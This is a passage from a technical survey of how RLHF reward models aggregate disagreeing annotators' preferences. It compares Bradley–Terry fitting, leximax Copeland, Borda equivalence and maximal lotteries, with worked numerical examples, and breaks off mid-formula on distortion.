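The setting is otherwise favorable to Bradley–Terry. Every annotator has compared every pair, so no data are missing, and each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward, the same form as the fitted reward. Any annotator's own weights therefore give a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference. Any average of the annotators' weights does too, because if ⟨θ_i, φ(x) − φ(y)⟩ is positive for every annotator, its average is also positive. So when a fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference, a better linear reward was available.

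### Theorem 3.1

The negative result covers a family of methods. Whenever an annotator prefers x to y, add ℓ(r(y) − r(x)) to a total, where ℓ is a loss function that is never negative. Then choose the weights that make the total as small as possible. Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues has two conditions:

- ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), or approaches one;
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

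For any such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the fitted linear reward violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

Bradley–Terry uses the loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^z), which is increasing and convex, equals 0.69 at zero and approaches 0 as z becomes very negative. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 + z), also meets the conditions because it equals 1 at zero and 0 for z ≤ −1. The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, z), for which a reward of zero for every response is optimal.

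The second condition is there for convenience, since convex losses are easier to minimise. Dropping convexity doesn't necessarily help. Ge and colleagues give an example with twenty responses and six annotators where a non-convex loss, which the theorem doesn't cover, also reverses a unanimous preference. This loss adds 1 whenever the reward ranks a pair differently from an annotator, so minimising it is a linear version of the Kemeny rule, a classical voting method. The majority preferences in the example impose seven requirements on the reward's weights that form a cycle, so the reward must break one of them. The loss is lowest when it breaks the unanimous one, which affects a single pair and adds six disagreements. Breaking any other affects three pairs, on each of which five annotators outvote one, and adds a net twelve.

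### Four responses

The published proof for convex losses uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four are enough. Suppose the first feature measures a response's length and the second its warmth, both relative to response c. Two thirds of the annotators have weights (1, 2), so they like long responses and like warm ones even more. The other third have weights (−1, 0), so they want short responses and ignore warmth.

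| response | features | larger group's score | smaller group's score | fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.867 |
| **b** | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.538 |
| **c** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **c′** | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0012 |

Response c′ is slightly shorter and slightly warmer than c. The larger group prefers c′ because the extra warmth outweighs the lost length, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. The groups disagree about the other five pairs. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives c the higher reward even though both groups prefer c′.

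To check this, take a pair x, y with feature difference v = φ(x) − φ(y), and let w be the share of annotators who prefer x. The fitted model predicts a share of σ(⟨θ, v⟩). Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(\sigma(\langle\theta,v\rangle)-w\big)\,v=0.$$

Each pair thus contributes its prediction error times its feature difference. This gives two equations, one for each feature, in two unknown weights. The solution, θ ≈ (0.329, 0.210), is the only minimum because the loss is strictly convex here. The last two columns below show each pair's contribution to the two equations.

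| pair | feature difference | share preferring the first | predicted share | length equation | warmth equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | (1, 0) | 2/3 | 0.581 | −0.0852 | 0 |
| a, c | (2, 1) | 2/3 | 0.704 | 0.0749 | 0.0375 |
| a, c′ | (2.01, 0.99) | 2/3 | 0.704 | 0.0758 | 0.0373 |
| b, c | (1, 1) | 2/3 | 0.631 | −0.0352 | −0.0352 |
| b, c′ | (1.01, 0.99) | 2/3 | 0.632 | −0.0353 | −0.0346 |
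| c′, c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0.4997 | 0.0050 | −0.0050 |
| **sum** | | | | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The reward of c′ is −0.01 × 0.329 + 0.01 × 0.210 ≈ −0.0012, and the reward of c is zero. Length has a larger weight than warmth in the fitted model, although nobody in the population values length more than warmth. The people who like length like warmth twice as much, and the rest dislike length.

The reversal is tiny. The model predicts that 49.97% of annotators prefer c′ to c, when all of them do. Weights that score the two equally would raise the total loss by only about 0.0005, from 3.90. The reversal also depends on c′ being very close to c. If c′ lies at (−ε, ε), it scores higher than c once ε exceeds about 0.026. Below that, c scores higher, but only by about 0.0013 at most.

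As in the running profile, the error is harmless if the language model always gives its top-scoring response, which here is a, but this does not hold for every profile. Suppose we replace c′ with a near-copy of a, at a′ = (1.95, 1.05), which is again slightly shorter and warmer. The fitted weights are now about (0.417, 0.051), which give rewards of 0.885 to a and 0.867 to a′. A model that always gives the top-scoring response would therefore always answer a, though every annotator prefers a′. Since a′ also beats b and c by two to one, it is the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always returns it.

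### Disputed comparisons limit the weights

If annotators agreed about every pair, doubling the weights would always lower the loss. The weights would grow without limit, and every pair would end up in the right order. Disputed pairs prevent this. When two thirds of annotators prefer x to y, the loss for that pair is smallest at a reward difference of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Any larger difference raises the loss on the dissenters' comparisons more than it lowers the loss on the others. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a budget for the size of the weights. Comparisons whose feature differences are large, or point in directions that occur often, have the most influence on how the fit allocates that budget.

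In the example with c′, the feature difference between c′ and c is about 1/158 as long as the one between a and c. The model's prediction for the unanimous pair is off by 0.50, nearly six times its next largest error. But this pair contributes only 0.005 to each equation, because each error is weighted by the feature difference.

The disputed pairs settle the matter between them. With two weights, the rewards of a and b determine all the others, and here

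$$r(c')-r(c)=0.01\,\big(3r(b)-2r(a)\big).$$

So c′ scores above c only if b's reward is more than two thirds of a's. Ideally, the rewards in each disputed pair would differ by 0.69, but this is impossible because the difference between a and c is the sum of the a–b and b–c differences. The best compromise gives b 62% of a's reward, which puts c′ below c. Most of the evidence that decides the order of c and c′ thus comes from comparisons that include a or b.

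The reversal depends on how often pairs are compared as well as on length. If annotators compare c′ with c a tenth as often as they compare the other pairs, the reversal persists until ε reaches about 0.23 instead of 0.026. At ε = 0.12, the gap between the scores is about 0.012, ten times the original gap.

The weights can be limited even without disagreement. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a case with a single annotator in which the weight vector must have length one. Suppose the annotator has weights (0.5, 1) and so ranks three responses in the order (1, 0), (−0.01, 0.01), (0, 0). The best fit points almost exactly along the first feature, because that direction best separates the first response from the other two. It therefore places (0, 0) above (−0.01, 0.01), reversing an undisputed preference. Penalties on large weights, which are common in machine learning, could have a similar effect.

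Halpern and colleagues give a general explanation. Training on each comparison both corrects the order of the two responses and widens the margin between them. With free scores, these two effects don't combine to reverse a unanimous preference, but they can when shared weights tie the margins together. Shared weights also explain why Hollender and Kraiczy need a fourth response. Three responses that don't lie on a line have only two independent reward differences, and two weights can produce any values for them, so Bradley–Terry behaves as it does with free scores. More flexible rewards need more responses before they fail, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomials and small neural networks can fail too, while suitably balanced comparisons can prevent the reversal with a linear reward.

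### The general proof and a slip in it

The proof of Theorem 3.1 starts with a, b and c at the same positions as above. A fraction p of the annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest rank c ≻ b ≻ a. Ge and colleagues show that for every loss meeting the conditions, there is some p above one half for which the best-fitting first weight is positive and the second is below a known bound. They then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c lies at (−ε, δε), with δ small enough that the fitted weights would rank it below c.

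If ε were zero, the copies would coincide with the originals. Each disputed pair would occur four times, and each response's comparison with its own copy would add a constant, so the best weights would be the same as for three responses. By continuity, the weights barely change when ε is slightly above zero. The copy of c still scores below c, even though every annotator now prefers the copy.

For that last claim, the larger group needs weights under which the copy beats c. The paper gives (1, 1), but these weights score the copy at −ε + δε, which is negative because δ is below 1. The larger group would then prefer c, so the preference for the copy would not be unanimous. Weights of (1, 2/δ) fix the error by scoring the copy at −ε + 2ε = ε, and they leave the rest of the intended ranking unchanged. The theorem still holds because the fitting procedure uses only the rankings. Nasipuri and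 colleagues noted the incorrect vector in 2026 and said that the proof still works once it is corrected.

### Majority directions are not enough

The four-response example also violates pairwise majority consistency. Two thirds of the annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, so this is the majority ranking, and their weights of (1, 2) produce it. Bradley–Terry instead returns a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ c′. Noothigattu and colleagues had already found that Bradley–Terry can violate majority preferences without any linear restriction, but their result depended on annotators comparing some pairs more often than others, whereas every pair counts equally in this example.

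One possible fix is to fit the reward to majorities instead of individuals, so that each pair enters the loss once, in the direction the majority prefers. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that goes below ℓ(0). If some weights produce the majority ranking, scaling them up brings the total loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and that pair has a loss of at least ℓ(0).

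The reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference, and changing the loss cannot prevent this. By Theorem 3.7, every rule that returns a linear reward and uses only the majority directions violates Pareto optimality for some annotators. The result depends on the linear restriction, since several classical voting rules use only majority directions and respect unanimity.

The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of them score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, c*, is a compromise that scores 1/5 on every feature. It beats every other response by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

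Every linear reward must therefore rank some extreme response above c*. For each extreme response, Ge and colleagues construct a group of five annotators who all prefer c* to that response. The groups all produce the same majority directions, so a rule that uses only the directions returns the same ranking for each group. That ranking places some extreme response above c*, and the group constructed for that response unanimously prefers c*. As in Kreweras's version of maximal lotteries, the directions alone don't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

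A linear reward can also fail to choose a compromise when no unanimous preference is at stake. In a smaller example from Ge and colleagues, three annotators each have a different extreme favourite, and all of them rank the same mild response second. That response is the Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery over these responses would always return it, but a linear reward can never rank it first, whatever its weights. Pairwise majority consistency, as Ge and colleagues define it for linear rewards, does not count this as a violation, because no linear reward can produce the majority ranking. Similarly, a linear reward could not rank a mix of criticism and praise above both a blunt critique and pure praise if the features placed the mix between them.

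### Leximax Copeland

The replacement that Ge and colleagues propose starts from Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. This classical rule respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and also everything that y beats, so x has the higher Copeland score. But a linear reward may be unable to produce the Copeland ranking. The new rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, gets as close as it can from the top down:

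1. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and consider only linear rankings that respect those preferences.
2. Among the responses that such a ranking can place first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Keep that response first, and choose the response with the highest Copeland score that can come second. Continue until every position is full.

In the four-response example, a, b, c′ and c have Copeland scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weights (1, 2) produce that order, so the rule returns a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, which preserves the unanimous preference.

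Ge and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties. It satisfies Pareto optimality by construction and pairwise majority consistency because Copeland's rule does. It also satisfies majority consistency, which means that if more than half the annotators rank a response first, the rule ranks it first. The fourth property is winner monotonicity, which means that the winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

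But the rule is not separable: two groups of annotators may each produce the same ranking and then produce a different one when combined. Maximal lotteries have a property comparable to separability for lotteries, which is a reason to prefer them if merging groups of annotators matters. The linear Kemeny rule is separable but can reverse unanimous preferences, and modifying it to respect them makes it no longer separable.

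The rule tests whether a response can take a given position by solving a linear program, which searches for weights that put each required pair in the right order with a margin of at least one. With m responses there are at most m(m + 1)/2 such tests, so the running time is polynomial, but the number of tests can still be large. For InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 reward-model prompts, with just two responses each and all of them in one list, the upper limit is about two billion linear programs. Nasipuri and colleagues also object to the amount of computation and propose an alternative that needs only one linear program.

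They also object to the rule's assumption that every annotator's ranking is linear in the features. As long as the assumption holds, any annotator's own ranking respects all the unanimous preferences, so the list of allowed rankings is never empty. The proof of majority consistency relies on the same fact, because it uses the ranking of someone in the majority to show that their favourite can come first. Without the assumption, unanimous preferences may conflict with every linear reward, and the rule then returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that testing the assumption requires complete rankings, which real datasets rarely contain.

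Ge and colleagues acknowledge that complete rankings are impractical, but note that their rule needs only the majority's preference in each pair and the pairs on which everyone agrees, and that one could estimate these from a sample. A few hundred annotators can show fairly reliably which response most people prefer, but they can't establish that nobody in a large population disagrees. This matters less when a handful of written principles replace the annotators, since one can apply every principle to every pair.

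Another problem is that Leximax Copeland determines the order of the rewards but not the distances between them, and a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on those distances. In the four-response example, the linear program's margin requirements allow weights of (1, 101), which give a, b, c′ and c rewards of 103, 102, 1 and 0. The gap between c′ and c is then as large as the gap between a and b, although c′ and c are almost identical. Nothing in the rule favors these distances over others that produce the same order. Bradley–Terry's distances at least reflect how many annotators prefer each response.

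Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not try to outperform existing RLHF methods. They offer a framework for comparing methods and leave engineers to decide how to use the comparison. Their conference slides state the negative result more sweepingly, as a failure of all reasonable loss-based methods. Theorem 3.1 guarantees at least one bad case for each convex loss, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur. Nasipuri and colleagues have since begun to measure their frequency.

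## The case for Bradley–Terry: Pareto optimality when every response has its own score

The reversals in the previous section depend on shared weights. If each response has its own score and annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit never scores a response above one that everybody prefers to it. The short proof also shows which voting rule the fit implements.

### Scores follow average win rates

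Take one prompt with m responses, and let P(x ≻ y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. When every pair is equally common in the data, the logistic loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{x\neq y}P(x\succ y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

Free scores allow us to vary r(x) while holding all the others fixed. Setting that derivative to zero gives one equation for each response:

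$$\sum_{y\neq x}\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=\sum_{y\neq x}P(x\succ y).$$

The right-hand side is x's total wins against the other responses, counting a two-thirds share as two thirds of a win. The left-hand side is the total the model predicts. So the model may be wrong about any single pair, but its predicted total for each response must be correct. A linear reward has to satisfy only one equation per feature, which allows the errors described in the previous section.

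Now let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m responses z. It rises with t because every term does. Adding the missing term σ(0) = ½ to both sides of the equation turns it into

$$f(r(x))=\tfrac12+\text{total wins of }x.$$

A response with more wins therefore has a higher score. Dividing a response's wins by m − 1 gives its average win rate, or Borda score. In an election, giving candidates a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival produces the same order.

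Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. These early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the win probabilities. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) gave the statement closest to the modern one in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*.

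*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF. It studies hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Its theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs and a reward that can be any function. It also adds a small penalty, (λ/2)Σr(x)², because the loss alone may have no minimum. For instance, if a response never loses, raising its score always lowers the loss. The penalty adds λr(x) to the left-hand side of the equation. This term also rises with the score, so the order is still the Borda order.

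### Unanimous preferences survive

Suppose every annotator prefers x to y. Anyone who prefers y to a third response z must also prefer x to z, so x does at least as well as y against every z. In the direct comparison, x gets a full win and y gets none, so x's total is at least one win higher and x has the higher score. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the slope of f is at most m/4, and without the penalty x's score exceeds y's by at least 4/m.

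The running profile gives these values:

| response | average win rate | fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2/3 | 0.530 |
| **d** | 5/9 | 0.174 |
| **c** | 4/9 | −0.174 |
| **b** | 1/3 | −0.530 |

Response a leads b by 1.06, just over the guaranteed minimum of 4/4 = 1. No annotator ranks anything between a and b, so the two have identical records against c and d, and the whole lead comes from their direct comparison.

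The fitted order respects the one unanimous preference but reverses three of the five two-to-one majorities: b over c, c over d and d over a. Annotator 2's ranking, d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c, reverses only one.

The guaranteed lead shrinks as the list grows. With 1,000 responses it is 0.004, which noise in a finite dataset could easily exceed. Ge and colleagues accept that Borda satisfies Pareto optimality but consider it impractical for RLHF, partly because a linear reward cannot always produce the Borda ranking.

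### Majorities can lose

In the colour example, blue beats each rival by three to two, for an average win rate of 60%. Red wins only 40% of the time against blue but always beats green, for an average of 70%. Green averages 20%. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks red first, with a score 0.31 points higher than blue's. It predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% do. It still ranks red above green, as everyone does.

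Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose a share p of annotators rank a first and b second, and the rest rank b first and a last. Then b has the higher Borda score whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. With ten responses, Bradley–Terry can give b the highest score even when 89% of annotators rank a first.

People have argued since the eighteenth century about whether this is a fault. In the example, red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from taking into account how strongly people feel. Maskin's weaker condition lets the collective ranking of two alternatives also depend on how many others each person places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several axioms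 that nearly all voting rules satisfy. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against the mathematician Donald Saari, a prominent advocate of Borda. Neither side disputes that unanimous preferences should prevail, and both rules respect them.

That guarantee covers only the preferences that annotators report. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda equivalence gives annotators a reason to misreport. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best could claim to prefer green to red. Red's average win rate would fall to 40%, green's would rise to 50%, and blue would come first with 60%. The fitted order would be blue ≻ green ≻ red, even though all five people actually prefer red to green.

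### When some pairs are more common than others

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia still give every response its own score, but let annotators compare some pairs more often than others. They show that, for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood estimation satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity but fails pairwise majority consistency and separability.

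Their version of Pareto efficiency differs from the usual one. It requires response a's score to be at least as high as b's only when a has beaten b more often than b has beaten a and, against every other response, a has more wins and fewer losses than b. These are raw counts, but a response can't usually qualify just because annotators compared it more often, since more comparisons tend to bring more losses too. They first consider a simpler rule, requiring a's score to be at least as high as b's whenever a has beaten b and never lost to it. But suppose a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once. The simpler rule would force all three scores to be equal, even though 100 wins are a good reason to put a above b.

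The proof is by contradiction. If b had the higher score despite its worse record, exchanging the two scores would make the observed choices more probable, so the original scores could not have been the best fit. The definition does not strictly apply to a and b in the running profile, because their records against c and d are equal, but the same argument works as long as a wins the direct comparison.

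Monotonicity means an extra win for a over b can only raise a and lower b relative to every other response. Noothigattu and colleagues see this as a reason for annotators to take part, because a comparison never counts against the response the annotator chose. But monotonicity also explains why the misreport in the colour example works, since each false vote for green over red lowers red relative to blue.

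Their counterexample to pairwise majority consistency has a beating b by 3 to 2, a beating c by 3 to 2, and b beating c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, but Bradley–Terry scores b 0.32 above a. The pairs have unequal numbers of comparisons here, but the colour example shows that Bradley–Terry can also fail when the numbers are equal. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority shares at random between 50% and 100%, Bradley–Terry failed in 16.6% of cases. With equal counts, the Borda equivalence gives a failure rate of exactly one in six.

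Separability requires that if response a scores above response c on each of two datasets, it also does so on the merged dataset. Bradley–Terry can fail this requirement only when some pairs are more common than others within a dataset. Otherwise, the Borda scores of the merged data are a weighted average of the separate ones, which preserves any order they share. In this idealised case of equal counts, Bradley–Terry has an advantage over leximax Copeland, which isn't separable.

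### Leaving out the obvious comparison

Even when every response has its own score, a Bradley–Terry model can reverse a unanimous preference if the comparisons are badly chosen. Suppose the three annotators of the running profile compare only b with c, c with d, and d with a. They split two to one in favor of the first response in each pair, and because the pairs form a chain, the scores can match all three splits exactly. This puts b ln 2 above c, c ln 2 above d, and d ln 2 above a. So b scores 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 higher than a, and the model predicts that eight annotators in nine would prefer b. In fact, all three prefer a, and more data on the same three pairs would not correct the error.

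This does not contradict the theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues. Nobody has compared a with c, so a has no wins over c, while b has several. The theorem's condition therefore fails, and the theorem does not apply to a and b.

Now let the annotators compare a with b as well, w times as often as each of the other pairs. By symmetry the three steps of the chain have the same size δ, so b leads a by 3δ. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

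$$\tfrac23-\sigma(\delta)=w\,\sigma(3\delta).$$

At δ = 0, where a and b tie, this becomes 1/6 = w/2, so w = 1/3. If annotators compare a with b less than a third as often as the other pairs, b gets the higher score even though it loses every comparison with a. For example, b leads by 1.11 at w = 0.1, while a leads by 1.07 at w = 1.

The guarantee does not require exact balance, however. Halpern and colleagues prove the Borda equivalence for any distribution D over responses, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from D. The Borda score is then the chance of beating an opponent drawn from D. If everyone prefers x to y, x does at least as well as y against every opponent, however common or rare, so x scores higher. Pairs sampled independently from a language model therefore preserve unanimity, even if the model writes some responses a thousand times as often as others,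 as long as there are enough comparisons.

Pareto optimality can fail when pairs are selected in some other way. A project that saves money by asking annotators only about pairs with no obvious winner would omit the comparison of a with b and could produce something like the chain above. A maximal lottery computed without the a–b margin loses its guarantee as well. InstructGPT's procedure avoided this problem within each prompt because labelers ranked between four and nine responses and every pair in the ranking became a comparison.

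### Many wordings of one answer

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it changes with the list of opponents. Suppose we add three paraphrases of a to the running profile. Annotators choose among the four wordings at random and otherwise treat them alike. Response d beats each wording by two to one, so its average win rate rises from 5/9 to 11/18. Each wording of a beats the other three only half the time, so its average falls from 2/3 to 7/12. Response d now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of a has changed. With maximal lotteries, the four wordings would share a's original probability of one third.

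All four wordings still score above b, since unanimity holds for any list. A free-score reward therefore remains efficient with near-duplicates, but its top choice depends on how many ways a language model happened to phrase each answer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, formalise the problem. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one hardly changes the existing scores, and gives the two nearly the same score. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting with a penalty fails this test. Their remedy gives each response x a weight w(x). Imagine drawing a point at random from the space of possible responses, represented as vectors. The weight is the probability that x is the nearest response on the list, so responses in a crowded region share that region's weight. The new loss is

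$$-\sum_{x\neq y}w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

If a, b, c and d had equal weights before the paraphrases were added, and the paraphrases are very close to a, the four wordings share a quarter of the total weight and a returns to first place. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, just as its frequency is the product of their frequencies when the two are drawn independently. The scores therefore follow a weighted Borda count, so a response that everyone prefers to another still scores higher.

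Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which language models wrote and judged answers to one prompt. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit considerably more than the weighted one. The guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually with distance between the vectors. That is doubtful for some pairs of sentences, since adding the word "not" may barely move a vector while reversing the advice. A strange response would also get a large weight simply because it is far from all the others.

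### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), Xiao, Shi and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it violates the majority axioms. They answer that real datasets rarely contain the disagreements that cause these violations. Labels cost money, so projects usually buy only one per comparison. The first theorem assumes that exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Different labelers may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. Under this assumption, Bradley–Terry satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

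The proof reuses the Borda argument. With one label, every share P(x ≻ y) is 0 or 1, so x's average win rate is the fraction of opponents it beats. Ranking by that number is Copeland's rule, and a Condorcet winner comes first because it beats all m − 1 opponents.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote and training on the result. Their second theorem shows that if every annotator ranks every response, the fit follows Copeland's rule for the whole group and satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency. In the colour example, the fit ranks blue first. In the running profile, a and d have two majority wins each and b and c have one each, so a and d tie, scoring ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above b and c. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already reduce their data to majority votes.

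The proof has a gap that a small change can close. The proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that finite scores minimise the loss. But a Condorcet winner never loses a comparison in such data, so raising its score always lowers the loss, and no finite minimum exists. The proof therefore fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, which is the only case where Condorcet consistency requires anything. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use restores a finite minimum and preserves the order, so the conclusion holds for penalised fits.

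A more serious problem is that with one label per pair, the majority on each pair is a single person. Suppose a separately drawn random member of the colour population labels each of the three pairs. Red beats both rivals with probability 0.4 × 1 = 40%, and blue does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. The theorem holds for the labels, but blue, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first less often than red.

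One label also can't show that a preference is unanimous. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto optimality fails under their first assumption. If the labels are x over y, y over z and z over x, all three scores are equal, even though every recorded comparison of x and y favours x. They consider this unimportant because no rule can respect every label in a cycle. But labels can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent and some preferences are unanimous. If a random annotator labels each of the six pairs in the running profile, the label for a and b always favours a. Even so, b gets more wins than a in 4 cases out of 81 and the same number in another 20. In those 4 cases b scores 1.10 above a, equal to a's lead under majority votes.

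The risk disappears if one person labels all the pairs for a prompt consistently, as when InstructGPT's labelers ranked whole sets of responses. With free scores and a penalty, the fit then reproduces that person's ranking, which respects every unanimous preference. Choosing the labeler at random and always giving the top-scoring response amounts to random dictatorship, so it is also SD-efficient when there are no ties. But it isn't a majority rule, and in the colour example blue would come first only three times in five.

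All of this requires each response's score to be set independently. A real reward model scores thousands of prompts with the same weights, and can't memorise a separate set of labels for each. If it treats a hundred similar colour prompts alike, their single labels average out to the population's shares, and red comes first again. Majority-vote labels would avoid that, and Xiao and colleagues present them as a simpler alternative to leximax Copeland, but with linear rewards these labels don't protect unanimous preferences. Xiao and colleagues also call the success of single labels largely incidental, a by-product of tight budgets.

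They also doubt that majority axioms suit language models, which produce a distribution of responses. They would have the model give a response 60% of the time if three people in five prefer it to the alternative. A policy proportional to e^r does this whenever some set of scores reproduces all the preference shares. No set of scores does so in the running profile, and there this policy gives b 14% of the time although everyone prefers a to b.

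For such profiles, Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the annotators into groups that Bradley–Terry can fit and averaging the groups' distributions. The result depends on the division, although they state that it doesn't. Take two annotators with the opposite rankings x ≻ y ≻ z and z ≻ y ≻ x. If they form one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a third of the probability. If each annotator is a separate group, x and z get half each and y gets none. In practice, they suggest estimating the distribution by the share of annotators who rank each response first, which is random dictatorship again.

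### Whether order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton, in *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2025), defend reward models on different grounds. They argue that a reward is good enough for later optimisation if it puts responses in the right order, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong. On this view, it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry predicts a 74% preference for a over b in the running profile when the true figure is 100%.

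This is true when the system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. With a KL penalty, the differences between scores matter too. The argument also depends on there being a right order. If annotators disagree because they want different things, Borda and Copeland can produce different orders from the same preferences, and Sun, Shen and Ton's criterion gives no basis for choosing between them.

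They suggest replacing Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. When every response has its own score, the classifier's prediction for each response is its win rate in the data. If the comparisons are balanced, this again gives the Borda order. In the chain of three pairs, b has won two thirds of its comparisons and a only one third, so the classifier also puts b first. If annotators compare a with b as well, a overtakes b at w = 1/3, as it does under Bradley–Terry.

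## The objection to both: Pareto efficiency ignores strength of preference and minorities

Comparisons show which response an annotator prefers but not how strongly, and efficiency, as defined so far, uses only this information. Critics object that this makes efficiency too weak a test, because a lottery can pass even when every annotator would prefer another lottery.

### A gamble that everybody would take

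In the earlier example of comments on a poem, the three annotators rank the blunt critique (a), the warm praise (b), the line edits (c) and the mixed response (x) as a ≻ x ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ x ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ x ≻ a ≻ b. As before, the maximal lottery always returns the mixed response. The mixed response has the highest average win rate, 2/3 against 4/9 for each of the others, so a Bradley–Terry model with free scores also ranks it first.

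Now suppose the annotators care a great deal about getting their favourite and very little about the rest:

| | a | b | c | x | even mix of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **annotator 1** | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| **annotator 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| **annotator 3** | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Everyone expects 0.35 from the even mix and 0.1 from x, so all three would rather gamble. Both methods nevertheless choose x.

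This does not contradict the theorem that maximal lotteries are SD-efficient, since the mix does not stochastically dominate x. Response x guarantees each annotator their second choice, while the mix gives them something at least as good only a third of the time. If x were worth 0.9 to everyone instead of 0.1, the rankings would be the same, but all three would prefer x to the mix. A rule that receives only rankings must treat these two populations alike, so its choice between x and the mix will be worse for everyone in one of them.

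Real annotators are less predictable, which helps because their choices then reflect how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose an annotator with utilities u chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how sharply choices follow utility. At η = 4.6, the annotators in the table choose their favourite over their last choice 99% of the time, but x over their last choice only 61% of the time. Responses a, b and c then each win 60% of their comparisons with x. The maximal lottery becomes an even mix of a, b and c, and Bradley–Terry scores these three equally, above x. Response x wins majorities again only when η exceeds about 15.

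### What comparisons cannot reveal

Noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference, but not enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Suppose, again with η = 4.6, that 18.7% of annotators value response y at 1 and response z at 0, while the other 81.3% value z at 0.1 and y at 0. The small group chooses y 99% of the time and the large group chooses z 61% of the time, so each response wins half the comparisons, even though y's average utility is 0.187 and z's is 0.081. If we swapped the names, z would be the better response but the data would look the same, so adding more annotators wouldn't show which response is better.

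Halpern and colleagues state in their survey that unless the probability of choosing one response over another is linear in the difference in utility, the share of comparisons each response wins cannot reliably identify the best one, even when there are only two responses. They also describe a partial remedy. Under some conditions on the structure of people's utilities, the distribution of voter types can be recovered from two comparisons per annotator, but not from one. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

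### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large the loss can be. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that all annotators make Bradley–Terry choices with the same sharpness η, though their utilities may differ in any way. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They let the number of comparisons go to infinity, so distortion does not include sampling error.

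For maximal lotteries, the distortion is exactly

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

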